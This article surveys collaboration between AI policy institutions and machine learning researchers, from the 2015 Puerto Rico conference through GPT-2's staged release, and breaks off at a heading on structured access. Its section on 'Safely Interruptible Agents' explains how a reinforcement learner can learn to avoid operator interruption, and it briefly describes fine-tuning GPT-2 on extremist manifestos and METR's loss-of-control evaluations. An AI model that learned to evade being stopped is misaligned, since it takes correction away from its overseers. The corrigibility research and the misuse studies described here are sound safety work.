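# How policy research institutions and machine learning researchers work together on transformative AI

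## Who the two groups are and why they need each other

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would have an effect on society comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Preparing for it takes knowledge from two groups. Policy research institutions are think tanks, university centres, non-profits and government institutes whose research aims to inform decisions about AI. Machine learning researchers build learning systems or run experiments on them, in companies, universities and non-profits. The most capable general-purpose models come almost entirely from a few AI companies, so policy institutions depend on other organisations' staff and machines. Since about 2015 the two groups have tried several ways of working together, from co-writing papers to placing outside testers inside the companies.

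### What "transformative" means

The usual definition comes from a funder. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that now calls itself Coefficient Giving and that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Transformative AI, he wrote, is roughly AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the coming of agriculture or of industry. Since this leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a longer definition with three alternatives, any one of which is enough:

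- AI systems could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition.
- They could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

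He wanted a looser term than the existing ones. Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means an intellect far beyond people in nearly every domain. A system limited to reading scientific papers, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments would be neither, but it might speed up science enough to count as transformative.

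Many readers took him to mean something smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributed the confusion partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which typically refers to a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the shift after the original industrial revolution was far larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

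In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) reviewed four existing definitions, including Karnofsky's, and found them all somewhat ambiguous. They proposed starting from "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. They distinguished three levels of such change by its breadth (how many parts of life it affects) and extremity (how large it is for its time).

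| Level | What changes for good | Historical parallel | Possible route through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance or drone swarms, with existing techniques |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces, automated decision-making |
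| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress themselves | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant work |

Karnofsky's definition belongs in the bottom row. Two officials can agree that AI "will be transformative" but want very different budgets to prepare for it, because one is thinking of electricity and the other of the industrial revolution.

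All of these definitions specify a result but not the technology that produces it, so engineers alone cannot settle whether AI meets them. A machine learning researcher can judge whether a system might soon do a scientist's work, but Karnofsky's test about wages needs a labour economist, and his test about surveillance and weapons needs someone who studies states and armies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that a government with enough money can already run widespread surveillance with AI; whether this permanently changes its power to suppress dissent depends more on politics than on technology. Lawyers have even more room to contribute. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, defines its field as the study and shaping of the "norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions" that affect AI, and it covers hardware supply chains, regulatory barriers,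 historical precedents and ethics as well as forecasts of the technology.

Economists have recently adopted the term too. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) borrow Karnofsky's definition for a draft research agenda, but add that the change would come over a much shorter period than the earlier revolutions, a condition in neither of his 2016 definitions. One measurable threshold they report is real output growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the industrial-age average. They are warier of measuring the share of human tasks that machines can do, because machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people performed in 1800.

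In July 2026 the phrase "transformative AI" appeared in a public statement, *We Must Act Now*, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "understand the economics of transformative AI" (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). They include 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, *We are driving in the fog*, 2026). The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* also lists two of the best-known machine learning researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and quotes the statement's forecast of a change "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The statement shows how widely a funder's working definition has spread, but signing it commits nobody to very much, because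 the forecast is hedged (AI "may" become that powerful) and the whole text is only 88 words long.

### The kinds of policy research institution

Academics at university centres largely choose their own questions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, helped fund the economists' agenda. Independent think tanks such as the Institute for Law & AI do similar research but don't teach students. RAND, an American non-profit, works mainly under contract, so the government departments and other clients that commission its studies set many of the questions. It also publishes on broader subjects, such as the sources of productivity growth. Government institutes are part of the state. Britain's AI Security Institute, the leading example, tests models itself and advises the government that funds it.

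Non-profit evaluators are the newest kind. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, and publishes its findings for governments, companies and the public.

METR is a policy research institution by purpose, but most of its staff are machine learning researchers. Its website names about two dozen technical staff and seven people in operations, with a separate policy team. The technical staff have done policy work too. METR prototyped a scheme in which a developer ties its planned safeguards to the measured capabilities of its models, and many AI companies have since adopted policies built on the idea. It also has a contract to advise the European AI Office, the European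 Commission's AI regulator, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. In announcing the economists' statement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributed the line about "driving in the fog" to Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR (Lichtenberg attributed it to Anton Korinek, one of the organisers). Any count of "policy people" and "technical people" in this field depends on how organisations like METR are classified.

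### What each side has

Industry produced over 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The companies have also stopped disclosing much about how they build their models. Fudan University's digest of the same survey notes that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without training code and that only four were fully open-source. According to United Nations University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the dataset or the length of training for several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training, as Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* points out, but such an estimate doesn't let them reproduce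 a result or check a safety claim. A university machine learning researcher, though trained to understand these systems, may therefore know little more about a particular one than a lawyer does.

Computing power is another obstacle because running a large model through thousands of test tasks costs money. Even METR, which takes no funding from AI companies, uses a significant amount of free model access that those companies provide.

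Some of what machine learning researchers know isn't written down. In 2016, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He relied less on surveys, which he thought were weak because respondents gave off-the-cuff answers, than on long conversations with three young researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He warned that the three were not a representative sample and that relying on them carried risks. His account is an early and unusually candid description of a policy-minded institution getting its technical judgement from people it happened to know.

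This kind of practical knowledge also matters for details of study design. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that it is hard to measure how much AI speeds up programmers because many now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, so timing a single task is no longer very informative. A labour economist who had never watched a programmer use these tools could easily design the wrong study.

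Policy researchers know what happens after a capability exists, including which agency has authority over what, how a statute gets through a parliament, which hostile groups have the means to exploit a new tool, and whom to call in a ministry. Machine learning researchers often underrate how much these things affect the outcome, and benchmark scores don't measure them. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a paper in which the economist Ben Jones argues that even with unlimited machine intelligence, innovation would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. In the same volume, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh argue that an economy in which AI agents trade with each other needs new rules, from contract law to market oversight.

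That volume also shows how much economists depend on machine learning researchers. It grew out of a September 2025 conference held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of academic economists. The organisers asked contributors to suspend disbelief and assume a technology like Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", with millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. This is a sensible division of labour, and Korinek defends it in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* on the ground that the possible consequences are too large to ignore, however uncertain the forecasts. But the premise comes from the head of a company that sells the technology, and the economists' results depend on details that the premise leaves out. Jones finds that covering many tasks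 matters more than brilliance at a few. Pascual Restrepo finds that the order in which machines take over tasks changes the costs of adjustment. An economist who wants to know which tasks will go first, and at what price, has to ask someone who works with the models.

Governments have the same gap. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, claims that the European AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity, and that non-profits have stepped in to help. Founders Pledge was raising money for those non-profits, which makes its account somewhat less reliable, but METR's contract with the office supports it.

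### Where their incentives differ

The two groups need each other, but cooperation has not been easy, partly because they publish at different speeds. The economists' agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), began with a workshop in March 2024 and existed as a draft by that November. It came out as a working paper in 2025, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists it as appearing in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, on 21 October 2026. Two years from draft to print is ordinary in economics. According to the agenda, the median forecast on the site Metaculus for a general AI system had moved from 2062 to 2032 in the four years before the draft. Evaluators publish faster. METR posted a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and written testimony to the US Senate eight days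 later.

AI companies guard their methods from competitors and thieves, while scholars need to show their evidence. Outsiders who want to see more usually have to accept terms. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Holding a company's secrets also makes an outsider a target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Policy researchers also leave much important work unpublished, which is partly why *Advanced AI Governance* estimates that it captures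 at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions.

Academics, company researchers and think-tank staff have different career incentives. Academics win posts and promotion by publishing papers under their own names, so a project whose results must stay confidential does less for their careers. Companies pay their researchers, often partly in shares, to improve models, and don't need them to publish. Think-tank staff want to change a bill or a regulation, which may take only a short memo with no new findings. The NBER volume offers policy frameworks but no policy recommendations, because the organisation's guidelines do not allow them. A think tank that left out recommendations would disappoint most of its funders.

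METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a non-profit. The economists' 2024 draft put OpenAI's expected spending on computing through that year at $5.4 billion, roughly 75 times as much. METR relies on donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies, but its donors include the AI Security Institute, which is also its partner. University economists do accept industry money. Microsoft and the Sloan Foundation support the NBER initiative behind the conference, industry pays part of the cost of Brynjolfsson's lab, and Ajay Agrawal's disclosure to the NBER lists paid speaking, consulting and two company boards. These ties don't prove that anyone distorted a finding, but they do mean that hardly any institution in the field can claim complete independence from the companies and governments whose decisions it studies.

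### Five ways of working together

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted experts in AI, social science and policy to work together more. They proposed fairly modest steps: workshops at the big AI conferences, discussion groups, and grants for interdisciplinary projects. Collaboration has since gone further, and five arrangements now matter most.

- In joint papers, authors from both groups sign the same text and have to agree on what the technology can do as well as on what to do about it.
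- Exchanges of staff move people between the groups through fellowships, government hiring and secondments, which are temporary postings while the home employer keeps the old job open.
- In outside testing, an AI company lets an independent organisation or a government institute run its own evaluations on a model, often before release.
- Scientific panels gather researchers from many institutions and countries to write down what the evidence supports and where experts disagree.
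- Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company, with access to its internal systems and its employees.

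## 2015 to 2018: conferences, workshops and the first joint papers

The collaboration began in earnest at a four-day conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. Its main host was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that volunteers had started in 2014 to keep powerful new technologies from doing large-scale harm. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival, helped organise it. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of both organisations, helped pay for it.

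### Puerto Rico and the first grants

AI companies helped shape the agenda from the start. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an 11-member scientific committee that included all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Half-day sessions covered jobs, when human-level AI might arrive, the possibility of an "intelligence explosion" (in which machines rapidly improve themselves) and the law. Google's general counsel sat on the law panel, and the session's speakers included David Vladeck, a law professor who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The organisers did not admit journalists and promised not to share any talk without the speaker's permission.

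Almost none of the participants made policy for a living. The organisers collected participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), and none lists a ministry or a regulator as a current employer. The policy side consisted mostly of economists, lawyers and philosophers, but it also included a senior manager from Google's public policy department.

The participants left with an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists DeepMind's founders and several Google staff among more than 70 early signatories. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time a magazine for AI researchers printed the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter described the work ahead as "by necessity interdisciplinary", ranging from economics, law and philosophy to computer security. Its main request was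 for more research, which a company could endorse without changing its plans.

Within days of the conference, Elon Musk, who had spoken there, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. Most of it was meant for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015). Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky would define transformative AI a year later, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 received grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

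The largest award went to the kind of mixed group that the letter had called for. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and CSER received £1 million for a joint centre where computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts would work together, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Other awards were small. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists a one-day summit on AI and the future of work, which the applicants wanted to hold in Washington so that policymakers would come.

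Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) cites the institute's figures that, after a year and a half, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or joined 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these figures prove little. It had grown more worried that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway as safety research. It also doubted that it would have funded any of the six policy and strategy projects directly, though it had not studied them in depth.

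Open Philanthropy also noticed that deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, was somewhat under-represented among the competition's winners. It suspected that the small budgets had put people off. Organisers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost, so academics who could already get money elsewhere had little reason to apply.

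The open letter helped prompt an official at the National Science Foundation, the government agency that funds much of America's academic research, to contact the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argued for language similar to the letter's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him could influence public research agencies more than it had thought.

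### A theorem about an off switch

In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who had both been at the Puerto Rico conference, published *Safely Interruptible Agents*. It was one of the first technical papers written jointly by researchers at an AI company and a policy research institute. Orseau and Armstrong asked how an operator can keep stopping a learning machine without teaching it to avoid being stopped.

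The problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn the most. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The designers want it to fetch boxes, but the shutdowns unintentionally teach it to stay indoors, because going out earns only 0.5 on average.

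Armstrong had earlier suggested paying the machine compensation for each interruption. The new paper takes another route: it treats an interruption as a temporary change in the machine's own behaviour, so that nothing in the task itself appears to have changed. If π is the machine's ordinary policy (its rule for choosing actions) and π_INT is the policy that the operator imposes, the chance that it takes action *a* becomes

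θ · I · π_INT(*a*) + (1 − θ · I) · π(*a*).

Here I indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because an operator has sent a signal, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. θ has to rise towards 1 over time, but it must start below 1 because a machine that is always stopped in the same place never learns what lies beyond it. A machine is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it ends up choosing what would be best if it were never interrupted again.

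A small example from the paper shows how a machine can fail this test. A reward one step later counts half as much as a reward now. The machine can stay in a first room and collect a reward of 0.9 at every step, which is worth 1.8 in total. Or it can move to a second room and collect 1 at every step, worth 2 in total, but there the operator can force it into a move that earns no reward. Once interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second plan is worth less than 1.75. A machine that counts interruptions as part of the task will therefore stay forever in the first room, where the operator can't interrupt it.

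Whether an algorithm has this problem depends on how it updates its estimate of an action's value. The algorithms below all add the reward just received (r) to the discounted value of a next action (γ times Q), but they differ in which next action they use.

| Algorithm | Estimate it learns from | Next action it counts | Safely interruptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · max Q(next state, any action) | The best one available, whatever actually happened | Yes |
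| Sarsa | r + γ · Q(next state, action taken) | The one it took, even if the operator forced it | No |
| Safe-Sarsa | r + γ · Q(next state, action sampled) | One drawn from its own uninterrupted policy | Yes |

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard textbook methods, and Safe-Sarsa is a small fix to Sarsa introduced in "Safely Interruptible Agents". The paper also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. This answered, at least in theory, the worry that a very intelligent machine must resist being switched off.

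Orseau and Armstrong acknowledged most of the limits of their results. The results assume that the designers have already written the correct reward. The proofs for the practical algorithms apply to a finite world in which the machine can get from any situation to any other. They describe long-run behavior, so they give little assurance about the first thousand interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all algorithms could be repaired as easily, and they named policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, as an open case. They also left designers to decide who may interrupt the machine and how. That question concerns regulators as much as engineers, and readers might have expected a paper written with a policy institute to take it further.

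The collaboration worked because Armstrong could do the mathematics. In the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement (2016), Orseau credited his "technical skills" and creativity, and Armstrong looked forward to more work with DeepMind. Such praise is expected in a press release, but the paper had also passed review at an established machine learning conference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit with which Armstrong was also affiliated, welcomed it as a new approach to "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that helps its operators to correct or replace it (MIRI, 2016). The result was useful to people who build learning systems, but it contained nothing a legislator could act on.

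### Asilomar, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute held a larger follow-up conference at Asilomar, California. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, reported 150 participants, including DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company (IIIM, 2017). CSER (2017) reported that all three of its founders spoke or sat on panels and that the Future of Humanity Institute also sent people.

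This time the organisers wanted an agreed text. According to the Future of Life Institute, they surveyed the attendees on each version of each proposed principle and kept only those that at least 90% supported, which left 23. Gizmodo described the discussions as often contentious, and reported that one principle was that AI developers should maintain a healthy dialogue with policymakers. Another was that research funding should cover law, economics and ethics alongside computer science.

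A rule requiring 90% agreement usually produces a text that leaves the hard choices open, because nearly everyone in the room has to be able to sign it. "Healthy dialogue", for example, does not specify what a company has to disclose, or to whom. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) still drew wide support. It lists 5,720 signatures, and a resolution introduced in California's legislature, reproduced by LegiScan, recites the principles. Politicians could use a one-page list far more easily than a proof about Q-learning. Asilomar is remembered for its text rather than, like Puerto Rico, for a grant programme.

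### Machine learning researchers as a source

Policy researchers could also survey machine learning researchers without writing a paper with them. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They did so because some people worried about superintelligent machines, others dismissed them as science fiction, and nobody knew how common each view was. Their respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached a roughly human level of intelligence.

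In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace, another Puerto Rico participant, and her co-authors surveyed people who had published at machine learning conferences. Grace ran AI Impacts, a project that looked for evidence about when advanced AI might arrive and published it for decision-makers. AI Impacts reported receiving $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from the Musk-backed grants, enough to fund one part-time researcher until September 2016.

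The answers in the 2017 survey depended on how the question was worded. This is a problem for a policy institution that wants a single date for a briefing, because the date partly reflects how the questionnaire was written. It also lends some support to Karnofsky's distrust of surveys, though the long conversations he preferred reach far fewer researchers. Whether they are surveyed or interviewed, experts on today's algorithms are not necessarily experts on forecasting. Later surveys asked researchers about their attitudes as well as dates.

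### From a workshop to a report on misuse

A meeting in Oxford led to the most ambitious joint work of the period. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) builds on the discussions there to describe how people might use AI to do harm, and how to forecast, prevent and mitigate such uses. Miles Brundage at Oxford and Shahar Avin at Cambridge were the corresponding authors, and 24 others were listed as co-authors.

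The authors came from a wider range of organisations than the attendees in Puerto Rico. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI, and Peter Eckersley worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen worked at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, and two other authors worked at Endgame, a computer security firm. A report on misuse needed people who knew how attackers choose their tools and how an army or police force would respond.

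Orseau and Armstrong only had to agree on definitions before proving their results mathematically. In a report on threats with 26 authors, each has to accept judgements that can't be proved, about which dangers are serious and who ought to act on them. One of the report's recommendations was that policymakers work closely with technical researchers. This was sensible, and the authors had done it themselves in writing the report, but the recommendation didn't specify who would pay the researchers for their time or what they would be free to say.

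### Too few people who could do both

By then the shortage of suitable people had become a topic of its own. Carrick Flynn and Allan Dafoe, who both co-wrote the misuse report, also wrote about what the field needed, Flynn in a 2017 essay on careers in AI strategy and Dafoe in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). The same shortage had already affected the grant programme. When the Future of Humanity Institute won its share of the joint centre in 2015, it was advertising for machine learning researchers and policy analysts at the same time, and one of its staff said in the University of Oxford announcement that the grants were enabling policy analysts "to engage in the field for the first time".

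Machine learning researchers and the institutions working on AI safety and policy often knew little about each other. Armstrong remarked in 2016 that the wider machine learning community knew relatively little about the safety problems he worked on. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, won funding for three workshops on the grounds that specialists in neighbouring fields were often unaware of each other's work and so repeated it. Some applicants for Open Philanthropy's grants couldn't tell what research was eligible or how to handle their universities' overheads. Open Philanthropy decided that in future it would ask people from the relevant academic field to check the application process before sending anything out.

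### Small circles and shared funders

Because so few people were involved, the same people often served as organisers, funders, reviewers, grantees and authors. Tallinn had co-founded the two organisations behind the Puerto Rico conference and gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Musk advised CSER, which then received a share of the largest grant from his donation.

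Open Philanthropy disclosed its ties to applicants in unusual detail. Five applicants had worked for or been associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the people deciding on the grant was a research associate. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two of Open Philanthropy's research analysts. Many of these people belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. At least eight of the 37 grants went to people or organisations in the movement, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would probably have pursued similar projects anyway.

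Individual reviewers influenced which proposals advanced. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, which Open Philanthropy thought was probably because of him, and four of those won grants. Amodei later signed the misuse report, as did Jacob Steinhardt, another Open Philanthropy adviser, and Helen Toner, who was on its staff. Several people from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee, also signed.

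Open Philanthropy replied that the panel had based its choices "consistently" on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety community. The list of winners gives this some support, since it includes established computer scientists such as Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State, whose careers did not depend on the movement's approval. A new field also has few competent reviewers who don't know the applicants.

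But the people giving this reassurance had helped to run the competition. Daniel Dewey administered it with the Future of Life Institute, and he was a friend and former colleague of one of the people deciding on Open Philanthropy's grant. By the time of Open Philanthropy's 2017 review, he had become its programme officer for AI risk. The review rests largely on his impressions and those of Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant. The Future of Life Institute's staff read both of the funder's accounts before publication. Some applicants had raised concerns about the make-up of the review panel at the time, and Open Philanthropy complained that the institute had led it to expect significantly more very strong first-round proposals than it found. The disclosures show how close these people were, but an independent review of the grants would have been better evidence that this closeness did no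 harm.

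## 2019 to 2022: release decisions, joint threat studies and technical staff in think tanks

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. A language model learns to predict the next word from a large body of text, so it can continue any passage a user gives it. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to invent news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had both signed the 2018 report on malicious uses, worked on the GPT-2 case. Brundage had moved from Oxford to OpenAI since that report.

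### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI had trained four versions of the model. Larger versions tend to write more reliably, so it released the smallest first and looked for signs of abuse between releases.

| 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
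| August | 774 million | The first edition of the report on release strategies |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code for a better detector |

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, and it had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this talk to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have caught the attention of some of the people it was worried about. The staff found no large-scale misuse, but their monitoring could not rule out misuse by intelligence services or skilled criminals, who don't plan on public forums. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

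### What the outside partners found

Four institutions studied the unreleased versions. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output.

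At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. They generated 20 continuations from each of the three largest versions and showed readers the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two largest versions' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for the real article.

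Picking the best outputs by hand makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study with an automatic filter. Readers often noticed factual errors but excused them because the story seemed plausible. The largest version was only slightly better than the next one down, mainly in its best outputs. This helped the case for full release, because the 774-million-parameter version was already public and releasing the largest one would add little to what a propagandist could do.

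The Middlebury analysts, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, studied fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a small set of texts so that it imitates their style and content. They assembled four collections: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist tracts. They trained a copy of GPT-2 on each and prompted it to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. They then used the last sentence of each answer as the next prompt, repeating this three times, to test whether the output could stay consistent with one position over a longer text.

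Word counts and clustering showed that the outputs mostly separated by ideology. The far-right version occasionally produced attacks on Christianity, apparently because one manifesto includes arguments against it to rebut them. A machine learning group could easily have run the training but would have had more trouble choosing the texts. The analysts did not test whether the output would recruit anyone.

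They also tried GROVER, a system built by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that can write and detect fake news. On a small sample, its accuracy fell sharply after GPT-2 was fine-tuned. But it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so an investigator would have grounds to suspect a network even if GROVER flagged only one or two percent of the network's posts.

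This can be more useful for policing a platform than high overall accuracy. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on a test set that was half human-written and half machine-written. But if only one post in a hundred were machine-written, and the detector were 95% accurate on both kinds, then out of 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones.

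OpenAI kept considerable control over its partners, who had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. They needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could withhold only on safety grounds. The published summary of the terms includes no appeal to a third party, so OpenAI would apparently have decided what counted as safety. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Kreps, McCain and the three Middlebury analysts also co-wrote OpenAI's report, which has 15 authors, nine of whom worked at the company. Their studies are informative, but they are not an independent review of the decision to release.

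### What machine learning researchers objected to

Some researchers thought that withholding GPT-2 would hurt people defending against misuse. GROVER's developers, led by Rowan Zellers, found that their largest model could detect text generated by GROVER models 92% of the time, and argued that this was a reason to release large generators. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits but replied that it also enables misuse and that no detector is perfect. OpenAI's best detector used RoBERTa, which does not generate text, and outperformed detectors built on a GPT-2 model of similar capacity.

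This answers only part of the objection. Detectors trained on the smaller versions' output did worse on text from the larger ones, so defenders still needed samples from the largest model even if they didn't need the model itself. OpenAI had published such samples in May.

Others doubted that secrecy could last. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University built and published a similar model in August, partly to show it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced plans to publish a copy too, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concede that "security through obscurity" could not work once OpenAI had described the model. They acknowledge that sharing models privately could disadvantage researchers without the computing power to train their own.

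The delay in releasing GPT-2 gave OpenAI time for research and other people time to get used to machine-written text. It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found little misuse, but it would also have found little if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

### Publication becomes a shared question

Machine learning researchers had usually decided for themselves when to publish a model. After GPT-2, they began to discuss the decision with people outside their laboratories. In March 2019 OpenAI co-hosted a discussion with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, and in June the two began a joint project on publication norms. Salesforce tried processes from the project when it released its own language model.

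The subject also came up at a San Francisco meeting that June, where staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain met policy researchers from Oxford and Cambridge. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, records suggestions that the Partnership on AI could offer a "red team" service to look for unintended consequences of research before publication, and that papers could routinely include a section on such consequences.

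A laboratory could not settle alone whether to release a model, because holding one back achieves little if a rival is about to publish similar work. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether any rival was about to publish a similar model, and afterwards it struggled to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended better communication between laboratories. They also suggested vetting outside researchers once for access to several models, so that lawyers would not have to negotiate each agreement from scratch.

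*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. It argues that auditors who depend on a company for access may expect to lose it if they report something unflattering. A board would have addressed the main weakness of OpenAI's partnerships, which was that the company chose its own examiners.

Staging also depends on keeping the unreleased model secure. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights, the learned numbers people need to run the model themselves. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days later, and estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

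### Structured access

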